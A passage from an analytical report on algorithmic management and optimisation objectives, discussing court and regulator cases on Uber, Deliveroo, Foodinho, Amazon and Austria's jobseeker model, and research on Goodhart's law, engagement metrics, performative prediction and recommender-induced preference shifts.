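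Uber's share of the fare is more disputed. In reply to earlier press reports that Uber took as much as 47% of the fare, a company spokesman said its share was not that high when averaged over a week and had been stable for many years. The study partly supports him, since the mean share stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

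Even if Uber's mean percentage per trip is stable, its share of total fares can be larger than that mean, because Uber tended to take a higher percentage of expensive trips. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, which is 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that what Uber kept after paying the driver, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of trip time. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, so part of the 38% rise may reflect generally higher prices. Uber calculates its share differently, by subtracting passengers' discounts and third-party fees.

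The researchers also claim that pay became less predictable, but this is the weakest of their main findings because the results are erratic. They trained a model on each year's trips and tested it on later years. The model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, which by itself would strongly suggest that drivers' experience had lost its value. However, the model trained on 2019 explained 83% of the variation in pay in 2024. Changes in Uber's records may partly explain this inconsistency.

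Uber's share varies as a direct result of dynamic pricing, since the commission used to be fixed. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that these drivers' hourly pay fell, but it can't show how much of the fall the pricing algorithm caused because, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge, demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers.

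### Unpaid waiting

In most months since 2023, the UK Uber drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Workers on other platforms also report long waits. In research covering the United States and a dozen other countries, some told Human Rights Watch (2026) that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting without pay. These figures are self-reported, but they are consistent with the 40% to 47% implied by the British pay data.

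Human Rights Watch also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Earnings that low could come from low pay per delivery, long waits or both.

Idle drivers are useful to a platform because they shorten pickups, but the drivers bear the cost of waiting. As one driver told Binns and colleagues, "They have no cost, but we have cost." If there are n idle drivers per square kilometre, in random places, the nearest is on average 1/(2√n) kilometres away in a straight line. With one idle driver per square kilometre, that is 500 metres. Three more reduce it to 250 metres, so the passenger is picked up sooner and the platform's figures improve.

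Human Rights Watch wants the national laws that implement the EU's Platform Work Directive to guarantee pay for waiting. At £6 an hour, the three extra drivers would cost the platform £18 an hour for each square kilometre, and its managers would have to decide whether 250 metres was worth the money. They might limit how many drivers can log in at once. Drivers who could log in would wait less, but drivers would lose some of the freedom to choose their hours that draws many of them to the work.

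## How workers and jobseekers are scored

Until November 2020, Deliveroo, a food delivery company, ranked its riders in Italy and let the highest-ranked book their shifts first, because it limited how many could log in at once. In practice, riders ranked highly by turning up for booked shifts and working at weekends.

### Deliveroo's booking order

Three unions in Bologna took Deliveroo to court over the ranking in 2019. According to the order that the Tribunale di Bologna issued on 31 December 2020, Deliveroo calculated two figures for each rider over the last 14 days worked. *Reliability* fell when a rider booked a session and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, and the app checked their position. *Participation* counted how often a rider made himself available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when demand was highest.

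Each Monday, riders booked sessions for the following week in an order set by these figures.

| Booking opened | For whom | Hours a rider could usually book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The top 15% | Up to about 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2 |

The hours come from Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups. His experience alone can't establish exact numbers, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that riders in the first group had more sessions to choose from.

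Deliveroo never told the court how it calculated the figures. If reliability was the share of booked sessions that a rider attended, a rider who booked 28 sessions over 14 days and missed two during a one-day strike would drop from 100% to 93%. Prisco said that late cancellations took him from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third. Recovery took longer for people with little work, because the figures covered the last 14 days they had worked. Someone working five days a week replaced all 14 days in under three weeks, while someone working one day a week needed 14 weeks.

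The unions objected that the ranking treated riders on strike the same as riders who had overslept. It also made no allowance for riders who were ill or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo answered that riders' reasons for missing a session were irrelevant because they were self-employed, and that they could protect their figures by cancelling before the session began, logging in and refusing every order, or working without booking.

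The judge rejected these answers. If strikers cancelled in advance, Deliveroo could replace them and the strike would have no effect. Logging in meant travelling to the delivery zone, which amounts to turning up for work. Riders without a booking could work only if places were left over. Deliveroo's website also warned riders that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower their figures, although the company claimed that late cancellations did no harm.

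The most damaging evidence came from Deliveroo's witness, who said that staff restored a rider's figures in two cases, when an accident had kept him from working consecutive shifts and when Deliveroo's site had crashed. Staff did this with a program that simulated attendance at the missed sessions. Deliveroo could therefore take reasons for absence into account, and the judge concluded that it had deliberately chosen to ignore all the others. She found *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The protected group here was riders who took part in strikes, because Italian case law treats union activity as a protected personal belief.

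The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling. It didn't need to order Deliveroo to stop using the ranking, because the company had abandoned it on 2 November. The ruling doesn't show how many riders lost work by striking. The unions only had to present facts that made discrimination likely, after which Deliveroo had to disprove it. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) calls the discriminatory algorithm "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the ranking.

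### Glovo's "excellence score"

Foodinho is the Italian subsidiary of Glovo, a Spanish delivery company. In June 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It also told the company to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

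Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, began a new investigation after Sebastian Galassi, a Foodinho courier, died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Staff disabled his account, and the system automatically sent him a deactivation message. The resulting decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), gives the weights that Foodinho applied to his account.

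Foodinho's score had four inputs, taken from the last 28 days on which a courier used the platform, with recent days counting more. For Florence, it was

E = 0.45C + 0.05N + 0.33R + 0.17H.

In the formula for a courier's score, C is the number of orders delivered, N reflects how often the courier missed a booked shift without cancelling, and R is customer feedback. H is the time worked during six high-demand hours a week, generally at dinner on Saturday and Sunday. The weights were different in other cities.

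Each input ran from 0 to 5, and the system stretched it so that the lowest courier in the city got 0 and the highest got 5:

x′ = 5(x − min)/(max − min).

It then stretched the total in the same way. The score therefore compares couriers with one another, and if they all improve by the same amount, nobody's score goes up. A courier who looks after her children at weekends and never works the high-demand hours can reach at most 4.15 before the final stretch.

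At 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, Foodinho's couriers booked their shifts, and those with higher scores had priority. The company said couriers could book freely, but its own records showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan were full every day, so a courier with a low score could find nothing left at the busiest times.

Foodinho penalised absence less than Deliveroo had. A courier could cancel without penalty until a minute before the shift, and missed shifts made up only 5% of the Florence score. But 45% depended on the number of orders delivered. A courier who rides slowly because of a bad knee, or goes home after two hours to look after a parent, delivers fewer orders, and the score doesn't record why. In November 2023 a court in Palermo ruled that three of the score's four inputs were discriminatory: orders delivered, missed shifts and high-demand hours.

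Foodinho argued that its staff supervised the score. An expert report for the company had found 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The Garante replied that staff had only corrected existing scores or changed shifts, and had not decided the scores. It also considered 198 changes far too few for a company with thousands of couriers. A Turin court had likewise found in March 2024 that the score led to fully automated decisions.

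The inspectors found a second score, a "rating" that Foodinho's staff could not explain at first. It was left over from an older version of the app, and the system gave every courier in Italy the same value, 4.5.

Eurofound (2024) reports that the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Foodinho had also challenged the Garante's earlier decision, from 2021, in court, and that case was still open when the company filed its defence in December 2023.

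### Prejudice in customer ratings

Customer feedback made up a third of the Florence score but was not on the Palermo court's list. After a delivery, the customer could give the courier a thumbs up or a thumbs down. That rating may reflect how the courier treated the customer, but also cold food, a slow restaurant or the courier's accent.

Foodinho told couriers that its inputs did not reflect sex, ethnic origin or other protected characteristics, even indirectly. The Garante disagreed, and wrote that an algorithm based on customer feedback is by its nature open to discrimination. If customers mark a courier down because of his skin colour, the formula gives him worse shifts without any manager having considered his race, though it would be illegal for a manager to give him worse shifts for that reason.

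*Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) examined about 13,500 workers' profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with odd jobs, and Fiverr, where they buy services such as design. On TaskRabbit, women had about 10% fewer reviews than men with comparable experience, and Black workers had lower ratings than other workers with similar profiles. The profiles don't show how well each person did the work, so the study can't prove that prejudice caused all of the difference. It does show that ranking workers by ratings would put some groups lower on average, even among workers with similar profiles.

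A formula like Foodinho's can magnify a small bias. Suppose R is the share of thumbs up, and couriers in the city range from 90% to 100%. Two couriers give equally good service, but one gets 96% and the other gets 93% because 3% of customers mark him down for his accent. When the formula stretches the city's range to a scale of 0 to 5, their feedback scores become 3.0 and 1.5. With the Florence weight, this difference lowers the second courier's overall score by about half a point out of 5. If couriers' deliveries range from 0 to 200 over the period, he has to make 44 more than his colleague to get the same overall score.

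Collecting more ratings averages out the effect of a run of slow restaurants on a courier's score, but not the effect of customers' prejudice. Couriers also have little chance of contesting a biased rating. Foodinho let them see their thumbs up and thumbs down and complain about them in general terms, but did not let them find out which customer or order a thumbs down came from.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

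Amazon's French warehouse workers carry handheld scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs the large warehouses, used these scans to calculate figures on each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. In *Employee monitoring*, CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes three indicators it objected to.

| Indicator | What set it off | What the scan didn't record |
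|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Whether the worker had checked the item |
| "Idle time" | No scan for ten minutes or more | Whether she was resting, helping a colleague or waiting for a machine |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A gap of one to ten minutes | Whether she had gone to the toilet or spoken to her supervisor |

The indicator for fast scanning was based on the idea that haste causes mistakes. Together, the three indicators defined a good worker as one who kept scanning at a steady pace. A seven-minute gap looked the same in the data whether the worker had stopped to chat or moved a broken pallet out of the way.

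The CNIL fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. It held that measuring interruptions so precisely was unlawful, because workers might have to justify every short break. It also thought it excessive to keep all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days, when weekly figures were enough to assess or train people. But it accepted that the company's delivery targets could justify a scanner system. The fine also covered weak security and video surveillance without proper notice (Trans.INFO, 2024).

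Amazon disagreed with the decision. Its spokesperson said warehouse management systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency (Insurance Journal, 2024). According to Piel (2024), in *France*, the company also said it had wanted to make workers' daily lives easier. Both claims have some merit. A supervisor who sees that scanning has stopped can send a mechanic or move staff to help. That is a reason to have the data immediately, but it doesn't explain why a manager would need a record of one worker's seven-minute gap four weeks later.

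Amazon announced its appeal in March 2024 (Reuters, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*, 2024). The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, has since cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land reports that it also reversed the CNIL's findings on the three indicators, so the 2023 decision no longer supports the claim that such measures are unlawful in themselves.

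The judges had to decide whether Amazon had a legitimate interest in collecting the data and whether that interest outweighed the workers' privacy. Whether a gap between scans indicates poor work is a separate question of construct validity, because a company can lawfully collect a figure that measures work badly.

### Austria's forecast for jobseekers

According to Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the country's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a statistical model in 2016 to score unemployed people's chances in the labour market. Its advisers were to use the model from January 2021.

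The model predicted whether someone would meet a short-term target of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and a long-term target of at least 180 days within two years. People with a chance above 66% of meeting the short-term target went into the high group, and people with a chance below 25% of meeting the long-term target went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group.

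The AMS planned to give the high group little help, since they would probably find work by themselves. The middle group would get most of the training courses and wage subsidies. The low group would get less of this expensive support and more counselling, some of it from outside organisations, to help with problems that kept them out of work.

The inputs included age, sex, nationality, education, health, care duties, the local labour market and past employment. The model's builders published one version of the short-term formula in 2018. In this logistic regression, being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the total that sets the probability. Care duties, which the model counted only for women, subtracted another 0.15, and being 50 or over subtracted 0.70.

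Suppose the formula gives a man under 30 a 70% chance, which puts him in the high group. His odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The total is 0.29 lower for a woman with the same record and a child to look after, which multiplies the odds by 0.75. Her chance is then about 64%, which puts her in the middle group. If she were also over 50, it would be about 46%.

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) studied the model's technical documentation and the policy papers behind it. They argue that a model trained on past outcomes turns employers' discrimination into a characteristic of the jobseeker, which can then limit the help she gets. The model also had no data on motivation or social skills, which matter to employers. Advisers were supposed to treat its result as a second opinion, but Allhutter and colleagues doubt that busy advisers would often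 overrule it. They link the design to pressure on the AMS to save money.

The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, had answered similar criticism when the formula became public, saying that the model reflected existing disadvantages in the labour market and that advisers would still make the decisions. His first point has some merit. If employers are less likely to hire mothers, an accurate forecast will be lower for mothers, and leaving sex out would hide this.

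A lower forecast, even an accurate one, can correct a woman's disadvantage or add to it, depending on which threshold her score is near. In the example, it moves the woman from a group that gets little help into the one that gets the most. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction could move someone out of the middle group and deprive her of a training course.

Even if the data contained no discrimination, the target would have another weakness. It measures how likely someone is to find work, but the agency has to decide whom a course would help. Suppose a course raises one person's chance of finding work from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first person gains four times as much, but a rule that reserves courses for people with middling chances would give the place to the second. To choose between them, the AMS would need to estimate each person's chances with and without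 the course. The model would also count 90 days in a badly paid job as a success but 89 days in a good job as a failure.

The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before advisers had to use it nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023 and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025, the lower court ruled for the AMS again. According to Eurofound (2025), the court found that the system did not breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that advisers kept full authority over decisions. PPC Land adds that advisers had training, interviewed every jobseeker first and could correct the model's result.

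These findings describe what the rules allowed advisers to do. The Garante could count how often Foodinho's staff had stepped in, but the Austrian system never ran nationwide under the planned rules, so nobody knows how often busy advisers would have overruled it. Anyone is unlikely to find out now, because VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the system's data after the 2020 ban and that the project has ended for good.

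## What the objective leaves out and how people adapt to it

Austria's model didn't predict whether a training course would help anyone, and Amazon's scanners didn't record why a worker had stopped. Every objective leaves something out, often without much harm. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks can still suit its users far better than a random one. The harm depends on whether what is left out conflicts with what is measured, how hard the company optimises for the objective, and how people respond. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have described this harm in several ways, based on quite different assumptions.

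### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Strathern's familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

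Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the *regressional* form, the measure contains some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the *extremal* form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal moved together. For example, an hour of viewing on an ordinary evening may be a good sign, but ten hours probably isn't.

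The *causal* form arises when raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Good friends comment on each other's posts a lot, but a notification that prompts more comments may not make anyone better friends. In the *adversarial* form, people exploit the measure for their own ends, such as when a publisher buys likes. A company that knows the size of its errors can correct for the regressional form by discounting high scores. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes abruptly as optimisation increases.

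Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They represent optimisation as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. If G and ξ are normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among the cases kept is, for large m, close to

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the videos' real value has a variance of 4 and the errors are independent with a variance of 1, this comes to 0.8m. As the threshold rises, the selected videos keep getting better, but M becomes less useful for telling them apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

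This assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If the discrepancy varies more and is negatively correlated with the goal, the formula can change sign. For example, worthless posts might get the most reactions for other reasons, such as an insult in the first line. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal is −0.25m, so a stricter threshold selects worse posts on average.

Rare, enormous errors also matter. For example, thousands of strangers may share a post only to mock it. If the discrepancy between score and goal has a *heavy tail* of such errors and the goal doesn't, almost every extreme score comes from the discrepancy. If the two are also independent, the selected posts end up no better on average than posts in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large discrepancies go with low values of the goal. The goal's average value then falls towards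 its minimum as the selection threshold rises. With one setting of their formula, raising the threshold tenfold cuts that average to a hundredth.

In these calculations, the company selects from existing posts, and nobody writes differently in response. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. Without it, a company can't tell from the mathematics whether its own feed is in the benign or the harmful case.

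### Paying for the task that can be measured

Economists modelled workers' responses long before delivery apps existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) consider an employee who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can't measure. In a well-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

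A simplified version shows when this happens. A courier puts effort x into speed and y into riding safely. The platform pays him b for each unit of x, and he gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of y. His effort costs him ½x² + ½y² + kxy, where a positive k means that working harder at one task makes the other more tiring. He does best with

x = (b − k)/(1 − k²) and y = (1 − kb)/(1 − k²).

When the two tasks compete (k = 0.5), a payment of 1 for speed leads the rider to put 0.67 units of effort into speed and 0.67 into safe riding. Doubling the payment raises his effort on speed to 2 and cuts his effort on safe riding to zero. When the tasks don't compete (k = 0), he puts 1 unit of effort into safe riding, however much the platform pays for speed.

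Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when an important task can't be measured, provided the employee does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks and the others into separate jobs. Neither remedy is easy to apply to a courier paid by the delivery, because the same person has to be both fast and careful.

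Amazon's indicator for fast scanning suggests the company expected that warehouse workers would trade care for speed, but the indicator doesn't measure how much care they gave up.

### An objective that omits part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a program that changes the world directly. People care about several attributes of the world, and the program's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

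Say a feed can fill up to 100 minutes of someone's day, with x minutes of entertainment and y minutes of news from friends. Their true value to her is √x + √y, so the first few minutes of each are worth the most, but the feed's objective includes only x.

| | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| The feed has filled the spare 40 minutes | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| The feed has taken nearly all of y | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
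| The objective's maximum | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Best for the user | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

At first the program only uses spare time, and the user gains. After 70 minutes, every extra minute of entertainment replaces news from friends, so true value falls, but it stays above its starting point until x reaches about 99. A company that compared the feed with its original version would see an improvement at almost every stage, even while true value was falling.

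Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the program could lower one of them a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. In this example the minimum is zero minutes, so true value can't fall below 10.

Their main theorem gives stronger conditions under which a program that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective eventually brings true value below any given level. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, pushing any attribute towards infinity, up or down, must lead to a result that is either impossible or worse than any given level. The second condition holds, for instance, if the benefits and costs of the attributes simply add up, each unit has at least some minimum cost, and further units bring less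 and less benefit for their cost.

Unlike minutes, savings can fall below zero and become debt. If y can also go negative, true value is 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and x + y can't exceed 10, then the point (5, 5) is worth about 1.99. Moving to (15, −5) raises x by 10 but lowers true value to about −146, and nothing in an objective that counts only x would stop a program there.

Companies rarely leave an objective alone for that long. They set limits outside the formula and change the weights, as X did with replies. The attributes may not compete either, since more time in the app could also mean better conversation. The theorem is most worrying for a fixed objective under strong optimisation, when whatever the objective omits can get very bad before anyone notices.

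Some of the effects an objective omits fall on people who don't use the system. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) call these effects *externalities*, the economists' term for costs or benefits to third parties. They also apply the term to effects on people within the system whose interests the optimisation omits. In their example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to cut queues, and its staff lose the informal conversations they had there. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, makes a similar argument about social media, where optimising for engagement leaves out the quality of public debate and the welfare of non-users. He offers no data on the size of these effects.

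An objective can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a program that receives a small reward for reaching a step on the way to the real goal. Suppose a dating app's engineers award 100 points when two people become a couple, after which both leave the app for 100 days, and 5 points for each day that the two exchange messages. Becoming a couple then earns about 1 point a day on average, so the app scores highest if they keep messaging and never become a couple. The paper's theorem covers one stylised case, in which the real goal brings large but infrequent rewards, though friendship and learning may fit that pattern too.

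### Users whose impulses and considered wishes differ

Gilbert and colleagues presume that people use Twitter to add something to their lives, not to maximise their time on the site. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the mismatch between what users want and what a platform maximises would remain even if the platform didn't need advertising revenue and wanted only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

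In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each is worth v on average to her considered self, who could be doing something else worth W. After each item, her considered self still wants another with probability q. With probability p, the item also appeals to her impulses, and she moves on to the next one without thinking about it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The expected number of items in a session is

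T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net value to her considered self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted. The second covers those she went through after she had had enough, and subtracts W for each. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Two feeds with v = 3 and W = 1 show the difficulty.

| | q | p | Average items per session | Net value to the user |
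|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 7 |
| Feed B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

The two feeds have the same distribution of session lengths as well as the same average. Each session is the sum of two waiting times, and swapping p and q only changes which comes first. Even with a million sessions from each, the company could not tell from session lengths which feed serves the user better.

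As a company raises p in feed A, sessions grow from 5 items to 8 at p = 0.8 and 12 at p = 8/9, while the user's net value falls from 7 to 4 and then to zero. If the company raises p further, she stops opening the app. Engagement therefore peaks when her net value is zero, and the company sees months of success before she suddenly leaves.

The gap can also arise without impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone longer than one short video that would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising users' value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. So whether viewing time is a fair proxy depends on the available content, and session lengths alone aren't enough to determine what that content is like.

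Other data can help. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so the number of visits provides information that session lengths don't. This inference fails if people also open the app on impulse, as many surely do. A company could also ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

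The model doesn't estimate how real users divide their time. It also assumes that a person's considered wishes are her real ones. But someone who thinks she ought to watch documentaries, and relaxes with comedies after work, may sometimes be right to follow her impulses.

### Activities that change when someone keeps score

These models all assume that people's values stay fixed while a company measures them badly. Nguyen disputes this in *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture, as he defines it, happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers them a simpler version, usually a number, and the simpler version takes over. For example, a man who starts walking for his health may end up pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps.

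In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, Nguyen compares this with games. Players take up the goal of winning for an evening because they enjoy the struggle, and then they drop it. But people have reasons for talking that don't depend on how enjoyable the scoring is. If the woman writes about her father's recovery to collect likes, she is no longer simply telling her friends how he is, even if every word stays the same. A more accurate Like button wouldn't solve this, because she would still be writing for the count.

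A defender of metrics can reply that people need numbers to act together and to show that somebody has been neglected. One Uber driver's complaint about waiting is only an anecdote, but Binns and colleagues counted the waiting time of more than 200 drivers and could show how far hourly pay had fallen. Nguyen accepts that numbers are useful in this way. They leave out most of the context so that people who share little background can easily exchange them.

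The reply works for figures that researchers, unions and managers use, but it is much weaker for scores that participants watch as they act. Exposing drivers' waiting time did not require showing them a running total. A designer can keep a count for analysis without showing it to the people in the conversation, though they may want that information.

The evidence for value capture consists mostly of examples that readers recognise from their own lives. Behaviour alone can't show that people's values have changed. Deliveroo's riders worked on weekend evenings to keep their place in the booking order, but they may have cared only about getting shifts. To tell a change of values from a sensible response to incentives, researchers would have to ask people about their aims before and after a score is introduced, then check whether any new aims remain once it is removed.

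### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a company uses a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

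θ* = arg min E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*),

where the minimum is over θ and ℓ is the error. In words, no other model predicts better on the data that θ* itself produces. If the company retrains on those data, it gets θ* back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe a feed. Without influence from the ranking, angry posts have a 70% chance of a comment. The feed gives more prominence to posts with high predictions, so each point of prediction above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. The first model predicts 70%, and the observed rate becomes 74%. After engineers retrain it, the model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the observed rate both settle at 75%.

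At that point the company's model is perfectly calibrated, and its error figures don't show that the feed produced five of the 75 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the more general point that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that look accurate.

Another model can have a lower error than the stable one. If the model predicts an 83.3% chance of a comment, the true rate rises to 76.7%, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The prediction is now too high, but it makes people more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. A company that understood this could reduce its model's error by steering its users.

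How much a company can gain this way depends on its power over participants. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define that power as a firm's ability to cause change among participants through an algorithm. In their theoretical model, it is greatest for a monopoly, increases with personalisation and decreases when people have other options. They also propose estimating it from sudden jumps in how a platform displays content, using evidence from existing platform studies.

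Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error function has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in people's behaviour. Without these conditions, engineers may have to keep retraining indefinitely. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, whenever a company uses it. That is doubtful for publishers, who still know how to write angry headlines after a company restores an old model. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real starting data, but they modelled people's responses instead of observing them.

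### Creators and drivers who respond to the formula

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, contrasts performative prediction with models that start from what each person stands to gain. Such a model can describe a video maker with a three-minute guide to fixing a tap. If 100 people watch it all, it earns 300 minutes of watch time. She then stretches it to six minutes. Forty viewers leave after one minute and the other 60 watch to the end, which raises the total by a third to 400 minutes, although 40 people left without the fix and 60 wasted three minutes each. She could also have raised watch time by making a better guide, but a formula that counts minutes rewards both changes, so she is likely to choose whichever takes less effort.

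There is evidence that producers try to respond, such as the European parties' complaint about Facebook's 2018 change and the trade press's advice, after X's release, to write posts whose links people would copy. Neither measures how much the posts changed.

Workers can respond together. Ride-hailing apps raise fares when requests outnumber available drivers, and they count drivers as available only if they are logged in. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were simultaneously switching off their apps for a minute or two, then logging back in once the fare had risen. The app counted logged-in drivers accurately, but that count no longer matched the number of drivers waiting in the car park.

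Each driver has a reason to break the agreement, because the only one still online gets the next passenger immediately. The tactic is easier in an airport car park, where drivers can see and talk to each other, than across a whole city. It also depends on drivers receiving part of the fare increase, which is less certain where a platform sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, as Uber now does in the UK. WJLA's report is good evidence that some drivers did this, but not of how much they gained over a month.

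The platform's engineers may see such a log-off as manipulation, while the drivers may see it as bargaining over pay. The log shows the same absence either way, so deciding whether to correct for it means taking a view on what drivers are entitled to do. The court in Bologna faced a related question when Deliveroo's formula treated strikers as unreliable riders.

### Preferences that the recommender shifts

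A program can also raise its score by changing what people want. Suppose a viewer watches 60% of the gardening videos a service shows him and 40% of the videos about celebrity quarrels. Each quarrel video it shows him makes him ten percentage points more likely to watch the next one, up to 90%, while his interest in gardening stays the same. If the program has to choose one subject and maximises expected views over the next three videos, it will choose gardening, which brings 1.8 views against 1.5. Over ten videos it will choose quarrels, which bring 7.5 against 6. The program only has to learn from past viewers which sequence brings the larger total, and needs no concept of persuasion.

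*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate, before a company launches a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. The method uses a model of users trained on records of past interactions. The researchers tested it on simulated users whose preferences they could know exactly. In those simulations, recommenders could avoid manipulative behaviour and still generate engagement if their objective kept them close to preference shifts that the researchers had defined as safe.

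The simulations show that an engagement objective can reward such shifts. They are much harder to detect in a deployed feed, because the log records choices, not preferences. If the gardener watches more quarrels this month, his taste may have changed, his friends may be talking about a scandal, or the feed may have shown him little else. He may also be watching the quarrels on impulse while still preferring gardening on reflection, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

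Better measurement wouldn't settle which preferences the program ought to serve. A viewer whose tastes have changed may be glad of an evening of celebrity quarrels that he would once have objected to. People also acquire tastes from teachers and friends, often gratefully, so a rule against all influence would forbid too much. Carroll and colleagues leave the designer to decide which shifts count as safe, but she can't simply ask the viewer, because his answer depends on whether she asks before or after the shift.

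## What experiments on feeds and recommendations have measured

Simulations can show that an engagement objective might harm users or change their tastes, but measuring how much this happens requires tests on real feeds. Platforms publish few of their own experiments. Outside researchers have mostly studied politics in the United States, either by working with a company or by paying volunteers to change a setting or install a browser extension.

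### Do people want what an engagement ranking selects?

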